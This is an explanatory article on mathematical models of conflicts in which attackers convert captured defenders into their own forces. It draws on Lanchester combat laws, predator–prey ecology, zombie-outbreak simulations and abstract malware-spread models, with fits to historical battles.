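# Can defenders win against adversaries that turn defensive infrastructure into their own reinforcements?

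## What does it mean for an attacker to grow on the defender's own resources?

An attacker grows on the defender's own resources when it uses what it takes from the defender to add to its numbers. An army does this when it enlists its prisoners. HIV enters immune cells, which would otherwise help the body fight infection, and uses them to make more virus. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, runs on each computer it infects and attacks others from there.

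In these conflicts, the attacker can turn the soldiers, cells or computers being defended into its own reinforcements, so having more of them may strengthen or endanger the defender. Which happens depends on how quickly attackers take defended units, how many attackers die doing it, and how many of the lost units reappear on the attacking side. Two kinds of mathematical models cover parts of the problem. Combat models in the tradition of the English engineer Frederick Lanchester describe forces that destroy each other, while consumer–resource models from ecology describe populations that live by eating other populations.

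### What happens to a unit under attack

When an attacker hits or overruns a tank, the tank may be destroyed, disabled, captured intact or used as material. If it burns out, neither side has it. If it loses a track, the defender is short of a tank until a recovery crew arrives. If its crew abandons it with fuel and shells aboard, the attacker can drive it away. If it ends up as scrap, the attacker can melt it down to build something else. In each case the defender counts one tank fewer that day, but the outcomes differ in how they affect the attacker's numbers and whether the tank comes back.

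Five symbols are enough to keep the accounts:

- $D$, the defended base, is the number of the defender's units that an attacker can attack and capture: soldiers, factories, cells or computers.
- $A$, the attacker population, is the number of active attacking units at a given time.
- $x$, the exchange ratio, is the number of attackers destroyed for each defended unit lost.
- $c$, the capture fraction, is the number of new attackers gained for each defended unit lost.
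- $a$, the attack rate, measures how fast one attacker removes defended units.

If the attacker only destroys what it overruns, $c = 0$. If raiders burn six of every ten trucks they overrun and drive off the other four, $c = 0.4$. If they capture every truck intact, $c = 1$, and each loss removes one defender and adds one attacker. When the attacker uses what it captures as material, $c$ can exceed 1. One infected cell can release thousands of virus particles, so $c$ can be in the thousands if we count particles, but is at most 1 if we count infected cells. Either count works as long as $x$ and $a$ use the same one. A captured factory may produce tanks for years, so its $c$ depends on how long one waits before counting.

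The two most important outcomes are containment and takeoff. In containment, the attacker population shrinks to zero while part of the defended base survives. In takeoff, the attacker population gains more than it loses, so it grows until resources run short.

### Lanchester's two laws

Lanchester's *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) sets out equations for how numbers affect a battle. It contrasts fighting with swords, where one man faces one man, and fighting with guns, where every man in range can fire at any enemy. A general who masses twice as many swordsmen on a stretch of the line cannot get twice as many blades into use there, as long as the line holds. When both sides have guns, the only defence is indirect: "the enemy is prevented from killing you by your killing him first." M. Osipov reached similar equations in Russia at about the same time.

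The gun case is aimed fire, in which each side's losses are proportional to the size of the other side alone. If $b$ is the rate at which one defended unit removes attackers, then

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -aA, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -bD.$$

Dividing one equation by the other gets rid of time and leaves $bD\,dD = aA\,dA$. Integrating gives

$$bD^2 - aA^2 = \text{constant}.$$

The constant keeps its sign throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the larger of $bD^2$ and $aA^2$ wins. This is called the square law because a side's fighting strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit and to the square of the number of units. If 1,000 defenders face 3,000 attackers, parity requires $b \times 1{,}000^2 = a \times 3{,}000^2$, so each defender must be 9 times as effective as each attacker to draw.

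In Lanchester's own illustration, the fighters on both sides are equally effective. A force of 1,000 that catches 500 of the enemy wipes them out and has 866 men left ($\sqrt{1{,}000^2 - 500^2}$). It can then fight another 500 and finish with about 707. It has then destroyed an army of its own original size while losing about 293 men.

In contact fighting, losses on both sides are proportional to the product of the two populations:

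$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -aAD, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -bAD.$$

The product appears because each side has to find its targets, and finds them faster when there are more of them. The attack rate $a$ is now a rate per attacker per defended unit within reach. Dividing as before gives $b\,dD = a\,dA$, so $bD - aA$ stays constant. This is the linear law. Lanchester's swordsmen also obey it, but in their case the reason is that spare men cannot reach the enemy. The defender outnumbered 3 to 1 now needs units only 3 times as effective as the attacker's.

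The difference can reverse the result. If each of those 1,000 defenders is 4 times as effective as each of the 3,000 attackers, the defenders win in contact fighting with 250 left. Under aimed fire, the attackers kill all the defenders and have about 2,236 units left.

In contact fighting, the exchange ratio is fixed at $x = b/a$, which is 4 here. Under aimed fire it is $x = bD/(aA)$, which changes during the battle. In this example it starts at 1.33 and falls toward zero as the defenders dwindle, averaging about 0.76 over the whole fight. The exchange ratio therefore keeps getting worse for a defender who begins to lose under aimed fire.

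Numbers count in this way only if the units fight together. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the example of a red force with twice as many units as a green one, each a third as effective. Red wins a single battle, with a strength of 4 against 3. If green can fight the reds in two successive halves, green wins and keeps nearly 60% of its units. In general, splitting a force into $N$ equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by $N$. The extreme case is a force whose units cannot help one another. A thousand computers that each protect only themselves fight a thousand separate battles, and their combined strength drops from $bD^2$ to $bD$.

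An attacker who can choose where to strike gains by concentrating its forces. Slavík and Švígler (2026) prove in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* that a force facing known garrisons on separate battlefields can inflict the greatest total loss by sending to each either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out the garrison, with at most one battlefield getting something in between. The best plan has this simple form, but working out which garrisons to attack is computationally hard.

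### An attacker that hides

Both of Lanchester's laws treat the two sides alike. Worms, infiltrators and guerrillas can usually see their targets better than the targets can see them, and S. J. Deitchman wrote down a model for that situation in 1962. In the version that Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, gives, the hidden side uses aimed fire while the exposed side shoots into the area where it believes the enemy to be:

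$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -aA, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -bD\,\frac{A}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the number of attackers at the start. As attackers die, the survivors become harder to hit. The same division as before leads to parity at $bD_0^2 = 2aA_0^2$, where $D_0$ is the starting size of the base. Compared with an open fight, the exposed defender has to double the effectiveness of each unit or bring about 41% more of them.

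That penalty is smaller than one might expect against an invisible enemy, and partial information removes most of it. In Kress's analysis, a defender who can see half of the attackers needs less than 25% extra effectiveness to reach parity, and one who can see 80% needs less than 8%. A defender who can see only a tenth still needs more than 65%. Kress concludes that a small percentage gain in kill rate is generally worth more than the same percentage gain in information, though the better purchase depends on their prices. These results assume that the two sides fight to the finish and that nobody changes sides.

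### How well the equations fit real battles

Testing these laws requires daily figures for strength and losses, and few battles have good ones. Analysts usually score the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

The square law's best-known success is Iwo Jima, the island that US forces took from a Japanese garrison in February and March 1945. J. H. Engel fitted the law to the battle in 1954 and judged the match good by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, redid the work by computer and found an $R^2$ of 0.994. This result is not decisive, because two other laws also fit well. The linear law scored 0.903, and the logarithmic law, on which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers,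 scored 0.941.

One problem is that Stymfal, like Engel, fitted the number of US troops in action, which changes fairly smoothly from day to day, and many formulas can fit a smooth curve. Another is that no daily record of Japanese losses exists, so the Japanese side of the fit rests on a garrison of 21,500 at the start and roughly zero at the end. When Stymfal computed the US loss coefficient day by day, it fluctuated and drifted downward, although Lanchester's equations assume it is constant.

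Predicting each day's losses in advance is a harder test. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the square law this way in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*. For Iwo Jima, they got an $R^2$ of 0.93 when they used all the earlier days, but 0.57 when they used only the last three. For Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of July 1943, every score for the square law was negative.

Kursk is the better test because daily data survive for both armies. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) found that the results depend heavily on which units are counted. No law scored above 0.13 when all combat units in the campaign were included. With only the units fighting that day, the linear law reached 0.55 and the square law 0.22.

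Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report a later refinement that split Kursk into four phases, including the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal. The scores for all three laws then rose to about 0.8. A method that used only the average losses for each phase, with no combat equation, also reached about 0.8.

Their own analysis is stronger evidence against the square law. Under that law, the side with more men should do better, but on days when the Soviets had more men relative to the Germans, Soviet losses were also higher relative to German ones, with a correlation of 0.70. They also found that for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many Germans were fighting. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more men where they expect heavier losses, but Pincombe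 and colleagues doubt that this can account for the pattern.

Studies of the Ardennes campaign, the German offensive in the west in the winter of 1944–45, have reached different conclusions. J. Bracken's 1995 study of ten days of the campaign favoured the linear law. R. D. Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fits. Lucas and Turkes, in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), attribute the disagreement to small choices of method, which determine which version of the equations fits best because many fit about equally well and none fits particularly well.

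| Battle and quantity fitted | Analysis | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, US troops in action | Stymfal | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Iwo Jima, next day's US losses | Liang and colleagues | 0.57 to 0.93 | – | – |
| Kursk, losses, units fighting that day | Dinges | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Kursk, losses, all combat units | Dinges | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Kursk, next day's losses | Liang and colleagues | below 0 | – | – |
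| Ardennes, losses, weighted strengths | Lucas and Turkes | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Some fits to the Kursk data score much higher. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) reaches an $R^2$ of 1, but it fits new coefficients for every day, so no data are left to test the model.

In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), Christopher Lawrence, whose organisation built the Kursk and Ardennes databases, counts nine failed tests of the equations and holds that no historical test has ever established the laws for ground combat. The list starts in 1977, so it omits Engel's study. MacKay is more forgiving, arguing that the equations describe a constant, tactically blind slaughter, and that people do not keep good records during one. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of small separate engagements.

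MacKay's defence of the laws may be right, but it makes them nearly untestable on land, and they should not be used to forecast casualties. They are more useful for working out which side concentration or concealment favours, and for checking whether a claim about numbers is consistent. For an attacker that captures what it attacks, measuring $x$ in the conflict at hand is safer than deriving it from head counts. The mathematics assumes identical, well-mixed units. Cells in a bloodstream and similar machines on a network may fit that assumption better than divisions at Kursk did, but that also needs evidence in each case.

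### Consumers and resources

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working separately in the 1920s, wrote down the standard model of a population that eats another. In the symbols above, with the defended base as prey and the attackers as predators, it reads

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = gD - aAD, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = caAD - mA.$$

Without predators, prey multiply at rate $g$. Predators remove them at rate $aAD$, the same product term as in contact fighting. Each prey animal eaten yields $c$ new predators, and predators die at rate $m$.

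Ecologists call $c$ the conversion efficiency. For foxes and rabbits it is far below 1, because it takes many rabbits to raise one fox. An insect that lays several eggs in a single caterpillar can have a $c$ above 1.

The predator population grows when $caD$ exceeds $m$, or when prey number more than $m/(ca)$. Below that level, predators starve faster than they breed. The two populations therefore rise and fall in cycles. Prey recover, predators multiply, prey collapse, and then predators decline. Real prey can't multiply without limit, so ecologists replace $gD$ with $gD(1 - D/K)$, where the carrying capacity $K$ is the largest population the surroundings can support. The limit might be grass for rabbits, or ore and labour for factories. Regrowth also matters to the attacker, since it can replace the prey the attacker has consumed.

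From the same equations comes the reproduction number, a quantity better known from epidemics. It is the average number of new attackers that one attacker produces before it is removed, at a stage when few targets have been taken. An attacker lasts $1/m$ on average, takes $aD_0$ units per unit of time, and gains $c$ attackers from each, so

$$R_0 = \frac{caD_0}{m}.$$

Above 1 the attack spreads, and below 1 it dies out.

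Consider a network of 1,000 computers on which each infected machine takes over 2 others a day at the start, and $c = 1$. Technicians find an infected machine after two days on average and switch it off for good, so $m = 0.5$ per day. The reproduction number is 4. The doubling time of an unopposed attacker population is $\ln 2/(caD_0)$, or a little over eight hours. The technicians' work increases it to eleven hours.

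If infections and clean-up both happen a hundred times more slowly, the reproduction number is still 4, but the unopposed doubling time becomes 35 days. A defender can use $R_0$ to predict whether an attack will spread, but needs the doubling time to estimate how long there is to respond.

The example also shows what happens when the defender relies on the attacker running out of targets. With no regrowth, the number of infected machines stops rising once the number of untouched computers falls to $m/(ca)$, which is 250. The infected machines keep infecting others even as their own number falls, and only about 20 of the original 1,000 computers escape. This is formally containment, because the attackers die out and part of the base survives, but it is a poor outcome for the defender.

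### The missing term

In Lanchester's equations, both rates of change are negative, so the total of $D$ and $A$ can only fall. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the term $aAD$ appears twice, as a loss to the prey and, multiplied by $c$, as a gain to the predator, so the predator population grows by consuming prey.

The ecological equations, though, have no term for attackers killed while taking a unit. Predators die at the rate $m$ whether or not they are hunting, so $x$ is in effect zero. But soldiers and immune cells do kill their attackers. A model of an attacker that captures what it attacks therefore needs both Lanchester's term for casualties and Lotka and Volterra's term for conversion, and the attacker grows if the conversion term is larger.

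In some combat models, one side gains strength from the fighting. Kress describes a counter-insurgency model in which government forces that cannot tell guerrillas from civilians kill civilians by mistake, and the resentment produces recruits for the guerrillas. The worse the government's information, the more of any additional fire hits civilians and creates recruits. But those recruits come from a civilian population so large that Kress treats it as constant. Government units never change sides, and a shortage of them does not limit guerrilla recruitment.

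Suppose 1,000 defenders meet 1,000 attackers in contact fighting at an exchange ratio of 1. Lanchester's equations, which have no term for defenders becoming attackers, predict that both sides are wiped out. If half of the lost defenders come back as attackers and fight as well as the rest, the defenders are still wiped out, but 500 attackers remain.

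## At what exchange ratio can defenders win when their losses become enemy forces?

In contact fighting, defenders can win only if the number of attackers they destroy per unit lost, $x$, is greater than the fraction of lost units that join the enemy, $c$. They must destroy more than one attacker per loss if every lost unit joins the enemy, or more than one for every two losses if half do. Defenders who meet this condition can still lose to a large enough force. Defenders who can all fire at the same few intruders do much better, and can stop a small attack even if each of them is a poor shot.

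### Adding capture to contact fighting

Lanchester's equations for contact fighting need one more term, the gain $caAD$ that predators get from prey in the Lotka–Volterra equations:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -aAD, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = caAD - bAD = a(c - x)AD.$$

The last step uses $x = b/a$. For each unit the defenders lose, the attackers gain $c$ and lose $x$. Multiplying the first equation by $c - x$ and adding the second makes the right-hand sides cancel, so

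$$A + (c - x)D = \text{constant}.$$

If $x$ is less than $c$, the attackers take the whole base and finish with $A_0 + (c - x)D_0$ units, which is more than they started with. Each unit the defender adds to the base increases the attackers' final strength by $c - x$. If $x$ equals $c$, the number of attackers never changes, and they still take the whole base.

If $x$ is greater than $c$, the attackers shrink by $x - c$ for each unit they take. Getting rid of all $A_0$ of them therefore costs the defenders $A_0/(x - c)$ units. The defenders win if they have that many to lose:

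$$A_0 < (x - c)D_0, \qquad \text{survivors} = D_0 - \frac{A_0}{x - c}.$$

These general-$c$ formulas, and the aimed-fire formulas further on, are derivations made here rather than results from the literature.

| Capture fraction $c$ | Exchange ratio $x$ | Attackers at start | Result for 1,000 defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 100 | 917 survive |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 100 | 857 survive |
| 1 | 1.2 | 100 | 500 survive |
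| 1 | 1.1 | 100 | none survive, and no attackers either |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 | none survive; 300 attackers remain |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | none survive; 201 attackers remain |

In the third row, the defenders destroy 600 attackers but reduce the attacking force by only 100, because 500 of the 600 used to be their own units.

Only the gap between $x$ and $c$ matters, so cutting the capture fraction by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the exchange ratio by 0.1. When the gap is small, the result is very sensitive to it. With full capture and 100 attackers, a defender at $x = 1.3$ keeps 667 units, one at 1.2 keeps 500, and one at 1.1 keeps none. If the exchange ratio is measured at 1.2 with an error of 10% either way, the defender could keep two-thirds of the base or lose all of it.

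Neither condition depends on the attack rate $a$. If attackers and defenders meet half as often, the fight takes longer but ends the same way. *Passive and active field theories for disease spreading* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a simulated zombie outbreak in which position matters. The outbreak lasts longer if people run away, but only killing the zombies ends it.

The formulas also apply only if every defended unit fights back, and most computers on a network can't. Suppose only a fraction $f$ of the units can fight, and attackers take fighters and bystanders at the same rate. The exchange ratio for the whole base is then $f$ times what it would be if every unit fought. If a quarter of the units can fight and every lost unit changes sides, each fighter has to be more than four times as effective as an attacker for the defenders to win.

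*Transition from Susceptible-Infected to Susceptible-Infected-Recovered Dynamics in a Susceptible-Cleric-Zombie-Recovered Active Matter Model* (2022) simulates a zombie outbreak in which "clerics", who resist infection better than other people, suppress the zombies. Even with clerics, there is a threshold between total loss and elimination of the zombies. Just on the winning side of it, more than 75% of the population becomes infected before the last zombie is gone.

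### The zombie model

Researchers have studied the case $c = 1$ as a model of a fictional zombie outbreak, in which a bitten human becomes a zombie and zombies die only when humans kill them. *You Can Run, You Can Hide* (Alemi, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2015) uses $\beta$ for the rate at which zombies bite humans and $\kappa$ for the rate at which humans kill zombies, so $\kappa/\beta$ is $x$. Its formulas for the final numbers are the ones above with $c = 1$.

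In the standard epidemic model, by contrast, infected people recover at a fixed rate whatever happens to everyone else, much as technicians removed infected computers in the earlier example. Some people always remain uninfected because the epidemic runs short of targets while recovery continues. In the zombie model, only defenders can remove zombies, so the zombies face less danger as defenders disappear, and nobody escapes infection.

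An attacker gains $c$ units at rate $aD$ and dies at rate $xaD$, so it produces $c/x$ new attackers on average before it dies. This reproduction number doesn't depend on $D$, the size of the base. In an ordinary epidemic, a defender can bring the reproduction number below 1 by exposing fewer units. That doesn't work here, because a smaller base offers fewer targets but also kills attackers more slowly.

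Alemi and colleagues assume that the rates at which a zombie bites and dies both grow with the number of defenders, so a zombie on a block of 5,000 people does both a hundred times as fast as one on a block of 50. They accept that this would be wrong for influenza, but defend it for zombies because zombies seek out their victims and each meeting is a duel. A worm that probes addresses at random also finds targets in proportion to how many there are. It faces danger in the same proportion only if the machines it probes can detect it and strike back, which most cannot.

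The nearest real case that Alemi and colleagues suggest is an epidemic that needs medical staff to suppress it. In the West African Ebola outbreak, infections among medical staff weakened the response. But the staff were a small part of the population, so the model would need a separate class for them.

### What chance does to a small intrusion

The equations treat populations as continuous quantities. A real intrusion may begin with one attacker, which can die before it captures anything.

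With full capture, a lone intruder either dies first, with probability $x/(1 + x)$, or takes a unit first, with probability $1/(1 + x)$. If it takes one, there are two attackers, and both lines have to die out independently. The probability $P$ that the intrusion fails therefore satisfies

$$P = \frac{x}{1 + x} + \frac{P^2}{1 + x}.$$

The solutions are $P = 1$ and $P = x$. When $x$ is below 1 and the base is large, the answer is $x$. For a smaller capture fraction, suppose each lost unit joins the attackers with probability $c$ and is otherwise scrap. Losses that produce scrap don't change the number of attackers, so only captures and kills count, and the answer becomes

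$$P = \frac{x}{c}.$$

Alemi and colleagues checked the full-capture version by simulating 100,000 outbreaks, each with 199 humans, one zombie and $x = 0.6$. The equations predict that zombies always win, with 81 left at the end, but 60% of the simulated outbreaks died out. This matched the formula, as did runs with 10,000 people at other values of $x$.

A few successes are therefore weak evidence that a defence is sound. A defender with $x = 0.6$ and full capture will beat three lone intruders in a row 22% of the time. If ten intruders arrive, together or one after another, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6%.

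The formula $x/c$ underestimates the chance that a lone intruder fails if captures come in bursts. For example, if $x = 0.75$ and each lost unit yields two attackers at once, so $c = 2$, the formula gives 37.5%, but the actual chance is 50%. This is because, for the same average gain, more intrusions make no captures when captures come in bursts.

Defenders who win on average can also lose by chance. In the fight that leaves an average of 500 survivors ($x = 1.2$, full capture, 100 attackers), the standard deviation is about 180 survivors, and the defenders lose the whole base in one or two fights out of a hundred.

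### Fighting the neighbours only

So far, any attacker could meet any defender. Alemi and colleagues also put one person on each site of a square grid, where zombies stay in place and can touch only their four nearest neighbours. The threshold falls from 1 zombie killed per person lost to 0.4373, so defenders on this grid can stop an outbreak even while losing more than two people for every zombie they kill.

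Attackers on a grid get in one another's way. A new zombie has at most three humans beside it, since the fourth neighbour is the zombie that bit it. Zombies behind the front soon have no human neighbours, so they can't bite anyone or be killed.

That protection depends on attackers staying put and on how many people share a site. In a second simulation, Alemi and colleagues divided the continental United States into squares about 3 km across, let everyone within a square mix, and let zombies wander between squares. They set $x$ to 0.8, a value that other researchers had estimated from *Night of the Living Dead* and *Shaun of the Dead*. Although that is far above the grid threshold, an outbreak that started with one infected person in a million took over most of the population within a week. Distance delayed the zombies' arrival in remote parts of Montana and Nevada, which were still free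 of them four months later.

*The Zombie Infection Model* (Bethuelsen, Broman and Modée, 2026) proves that on a tree, a network without loops, a higher infection rate never makes endless spread less likely, and shows that it can on some networks with loops. So a threshold measured on one network may not hold on another. A worm that picks addresses at random is close to the well-mixed case, while an intruder who can move only between machines that trust each other is closer to the grid.

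### When defenders can all fire at once

Under aimed fire, attackers take units at rate $aA$ and keep a fraction $c$ of them:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -aA, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -bD + caA.$$

The exchange ratio now changes as the battle goes on, so the useful quantity to follow is the number of attackers per defender, $A/D$. Differentiating it and substituting the two equations gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{A}{D}\right) = a\left(\frac{A}{D}\right)^2 + ca\,\frac{A}{D} - b.$$

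For a small enough $A/D$ the right-hand side is negative, so the ratio falls and keeps falling until no attackers remain. For a large one it rises until there are no defenders. The dividing line between the two is where the right-hand side is zero:

$$\frac{A_0}{D_0} = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 4b/a} - c}{2}.$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives $\sqrt{b/a}$, the dividing line for ordinary aimed fire that Slavík and Švígler also use. If attackers and defenders shoot equally well, full capture lowers the break-even ratio from 1 to 0.618, so 1,000 defenders can hold off only 618 attackers instead of just under 1,000.

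| Defender's effectiveness relative to attacker's ($b/a$) | Break-even $A_0/D_0$, no capture | Half captured | All captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Capture takes the largest share from defenders who rely on numbers. Turning the formula round shows how effective each defender has to be, relative to an attacker, to hold off $r$ attackers per defender:

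$$\frac{b}{a} = r^2 + cr.$$

For a defender outnumbered 3 to 1, full capture raises the required effectiveness from 9 to 12. For a defender with ten times as many units as the attacker, it raises the requirement elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11, which is still easy to meet.

The number of survivors also has a formula. If $\rho$ is the break-even ratio and $\sigma = \rho + c$, a winning defender keeps

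$$\left[\left(D_0 - \frac{A_0}{\rho}\right)^{\rho}\left(D_0 + \frac{A_0}{\sigma}\right)^{\sigma}\right]^{1/(\rho + \sigma)}.$$

In Lanchester's example of 1,000 defenders against 500 attackers with equal firepower per unit, 866 defenders survive if losses are simply destroyed, but only 769 survive if every lost defender joins the enemy. Against 600 attackers, the number of survivors falls from 800 to 473. Against 700, it falls from 714 to zero.

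Aimed fire differs most from contact fighting when the intrusion is small. Suppose each of 1,000 defenders is a hundredth as effective as an attacker, and every lost unit changes sides. Under aimed fire, the defenders can still defeat up to nine intruders, because all 1,000 shoot at the same few targets. In contact fighting with the same relative effectiveness, one intruder takes the whole base with 99% probability, because nearly all the defenders are somewhere else when it attacks.

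Whether a large base can really bring all its fire to bear is doubtful. MacKay points out that a force with an enormous advantage in numbers may be unable to use it, since at first its kills depend only on how many enemies there are to shoot. Suppose at most $k$ defenders can engage any one intruder. Each intruder then gains $ca$ units per unit of time, while the defenders remove intruders at a rate of $kb$ each. A small intrusion dies out only if

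$$k > \frac{ca}{b}.$$

In the last example, more than 100 of the weak defenders would have to reach each intruder. The other 900 would have no effect.

In an intermediate case, defenders meet intruders by contact but work better in larger groups. *Perturbations in Epidemiological Models When Zombies Attack, We Can Survive!* (Allen, Jens and Wendt, 2022) models this by letting the rate at which humans kill zombies grow as $D^{1+\mu}$ instead of $D$. Its starting rates, taken from an earlier zombie paper, imply $x = 0.53$ and a human defeat. By the paper's formula, $\mu$ needs to be only about 0.09 for small outbreaks to die out in a population of 1,000. At that value, doubling the population multiplies each zombie's death rate by 2.13 instead of 2.

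That is surprisingly little teamwork, but Allen and colleagues chose the exponent to demonstrate a mathematical method and had no data on actual fighting. The benefit also shrinks as the number of defenders falls, so it protects only against small outbreaks. Attackers may gain from teamwork too, in which case the threshold would also depend on their numbers.

### Combat models with revolts and malware

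Military researchers have modeled parts of this problem. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models a government and rebels fighting over populated territory. Whatever one side loses, the other gains, and nothing is destroyed. Each side fights better where the local people support it.

In this model, the outcome depends on how many people support each side and how much better each side fights among its own supporters. The starting sizes of the forces don't affect who wins, provided each side begins with some friendly territory. If 60% of the population supports the government, the government wins outright only if the rebels' attack rate in rebel-supporting areas is less than 1.5 times the government's rate there. If neither side can win on the other's ground, the result is a stalemate. Early losses matter less than in the equations above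 because either side can retake lost ground, while a defender in those equations never gets a unit back.

Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test the model. In June 2011 they wrote that the most likely outcome in Libya was a long stalemate, unless foreign powers helped the rebels attack areas loyal to the regime. NATO kept bombing, and Tripoli fell that August. The model allowed for this outcome, so the fall of Tripoli doesn't refute it, but it offers little support either.

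Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, deal with malware, which is closer to the worms and intruders considered here. They combine Lanchester's aimed fire with an epidemic that spreads inside one of the forces. The defended base has three parts: $S$ units that are vulnerable to the malware, $I$ that are infected, and $R$ that have a patch, a software fix that makes them immune. In the notation used here,

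$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -b(S + R) - b_I I,$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\xi SI - \eta SR - aA\frac{S}{D}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \xi SI - \eta IR - aA\frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \eta R(S + I) - aA\frac{R}{D}.$$

Infected units pass on the malware at rate $\xi$, and patched units pass on the patch at rate $\eta$. Infected units keep fighting, but with lower effectiveness $b_I$. Enemy fire is spread across all three groups in proportion to their size. Ignoring combat losses, the infection grows as long as $\xi S > \eta R$.

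Adding the last three equations gives $dD/dt = -aA$, as in Lanchester. The malware removes no units from the defended base and adds none to the attackers, so the capture fraction is zero. Leaving out capture understates how effective the defenders must be. Suppose two forces of 1,000 are equally effective, and malware completely disables 200 units on one side. The remaining 800 must be 1.56 times as effective as their enemies to draw. If the 200 units join the enemy instead, the 800 face 1,200 and must be 2.25 times as effective, even if the enemy captures nothing more.

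Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, considers battles in which both sides can carry malware. In one example, two identical forces of 1,000 destroy each other if neither is infected. If one force starts with a single infected unit, the other wins clearly. Starting with 50 or even 500 infected units makes little further difference, because the malware spreads much faster than the battle progresses.

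In that setting, patching helps a force more than slowing the spread of malware. In one of Yildiz's examples, both forces have some malware, and the one with 13% more units wins. Cutting its patch rate by about 44% turns the victory into a draw, but it still wins if the malware inside it spreads 160 times as fast. In another example, a force that is more than twice as effective as its enemy loses because of an infection, but wins if its patch rate is 50% higher.

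These results depend on the malware and the battle running at comparable speeds, which Yildiz warns may not happen. If the infection is over in minutes and the battle lasts for weeks, the infection either decides the battle or hardly matters, and small changes in the rates make no difference.

In Schramm and Gaver's equations, patching also begins as soon as the malware starts to spread. An earlier paper, *Differential Equation Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics* (Schramm and Dimitrov, 2012), includes the delay before detection. Defenders monitor a few sentinel machines and can start distributing a patch only after one of them detects the malware. Suppose 10 of 1,000 machines are sentinels, and an infected sentinel has an even chance of raising the alarm in each round. The chance of detection in a round is about 7% when 10 machines are infected and 50% when 100 are. An outbreak therefore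 tends to be well under way before patching begins.

Draeger and Öttl (2018) extended this line of work in *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*. Their equations cover aimed fire, contact fighting and a range of other combat laws. In their model, infected units can take longer to patch than healthy ones, and the malware, patching and shooting can start at different times. They drew the parameters at random and simulated 7,150 battles for each class of scenario.

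Malware reversed the result of the physical battle in a significant fraction of the runs, and it tended to even out unequal forces. The most aggressive malware was not always the attacker's best choice. One likely reason is that an infection does the most damage if it peaks during the battle, and a very fast one can peak too early. Starting countermeasures as early as possible was also not always best for the defender.

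These runs can't show how often malware would reverse a real battle. Draeger and Öttl chose the parameter ranges by judgement, had no real combined battles to compare with, and regard the numbers as specific to their example. Their model also excludes reinforcements. As in Schramm and Gaver's model, infected units fight less well but never change sides, so an attacker can weaken the defender's units but can't add them to its own force.

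## Does rebuilding help the defender or feed the attacker?

Rebuilding helps defenders whose exchange ratio $x$ is above the capture fraction $c$, as long as enough of the base survives to rebuild from. When $x$ is below $c$, the attacker gains more than it loses with each unit it takes, and a base above a certain size can sustain an attacker population indefinitely. Beyond that size, extra production increases the attacker's numbers in the long run but not the defender's.

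### Adding regrowth

In the fights so far, defenders never replaced a loss. Suppose the base regrows at rate $r$ when it is small and more slowly as it nears $K$, its undamaged size. Suppose also that attackers drop out at a rate $m$ that has nothing to do with the defenders they meet, because they starve or wear out. In contact fighting,

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = rD\left(1 - \frac{D}{K}\right) - aAD, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = a(c - x)AD - mA.$$

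These are the predator–prey equations with limited prey growth, except that $c - x$ replaces $c$.

If $x$ exceeds $c$, the number of attackers falls from the first day, and the base recovers once few enough remain. The danger is that they destroy it before then. Take $m = 0$, the worst case for the defender, and an undamaged base at the start. Dividing one equation by the other gives $D$ as a function of $A$, and its lowest value is

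$$D_{\min} = K - \frac{A_0}{x - c}\,\theta^{\theta/(1-\theta)}, \qquad \theta = \frac{r}{a(x - c)K}.$$

The fraction $A_0/(x - c)$ is the cost of the fight without rebuilding. The factor after it is always below 1 and shrinks as rebuilding gets faster.

In an earlier example with full capture, $x = 1.2$ and 100 attackers, 1,000 defenders ended with 500. With rebuilding at $r = 0.05$ per day, which doubles a small base in two weeks, and $a = 0.001$ per day, the base never falls below about 685 and later recovers completely. It could withstand 317 attackers instead of 200. If rebuilding is ten times slower, the base falls to about 545, so slow rebuilding repairs the damage afterwards but hardly affects the fight.

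Without regrowth, the attack rate $a$ didn't affect who won. With regrowth it does, because a slower attack leaves more time to rebuild. Running away from zombies therefore helps people who can raise reinforcements in the meantime. Halving $a$ raises the low point from 685 to 750.

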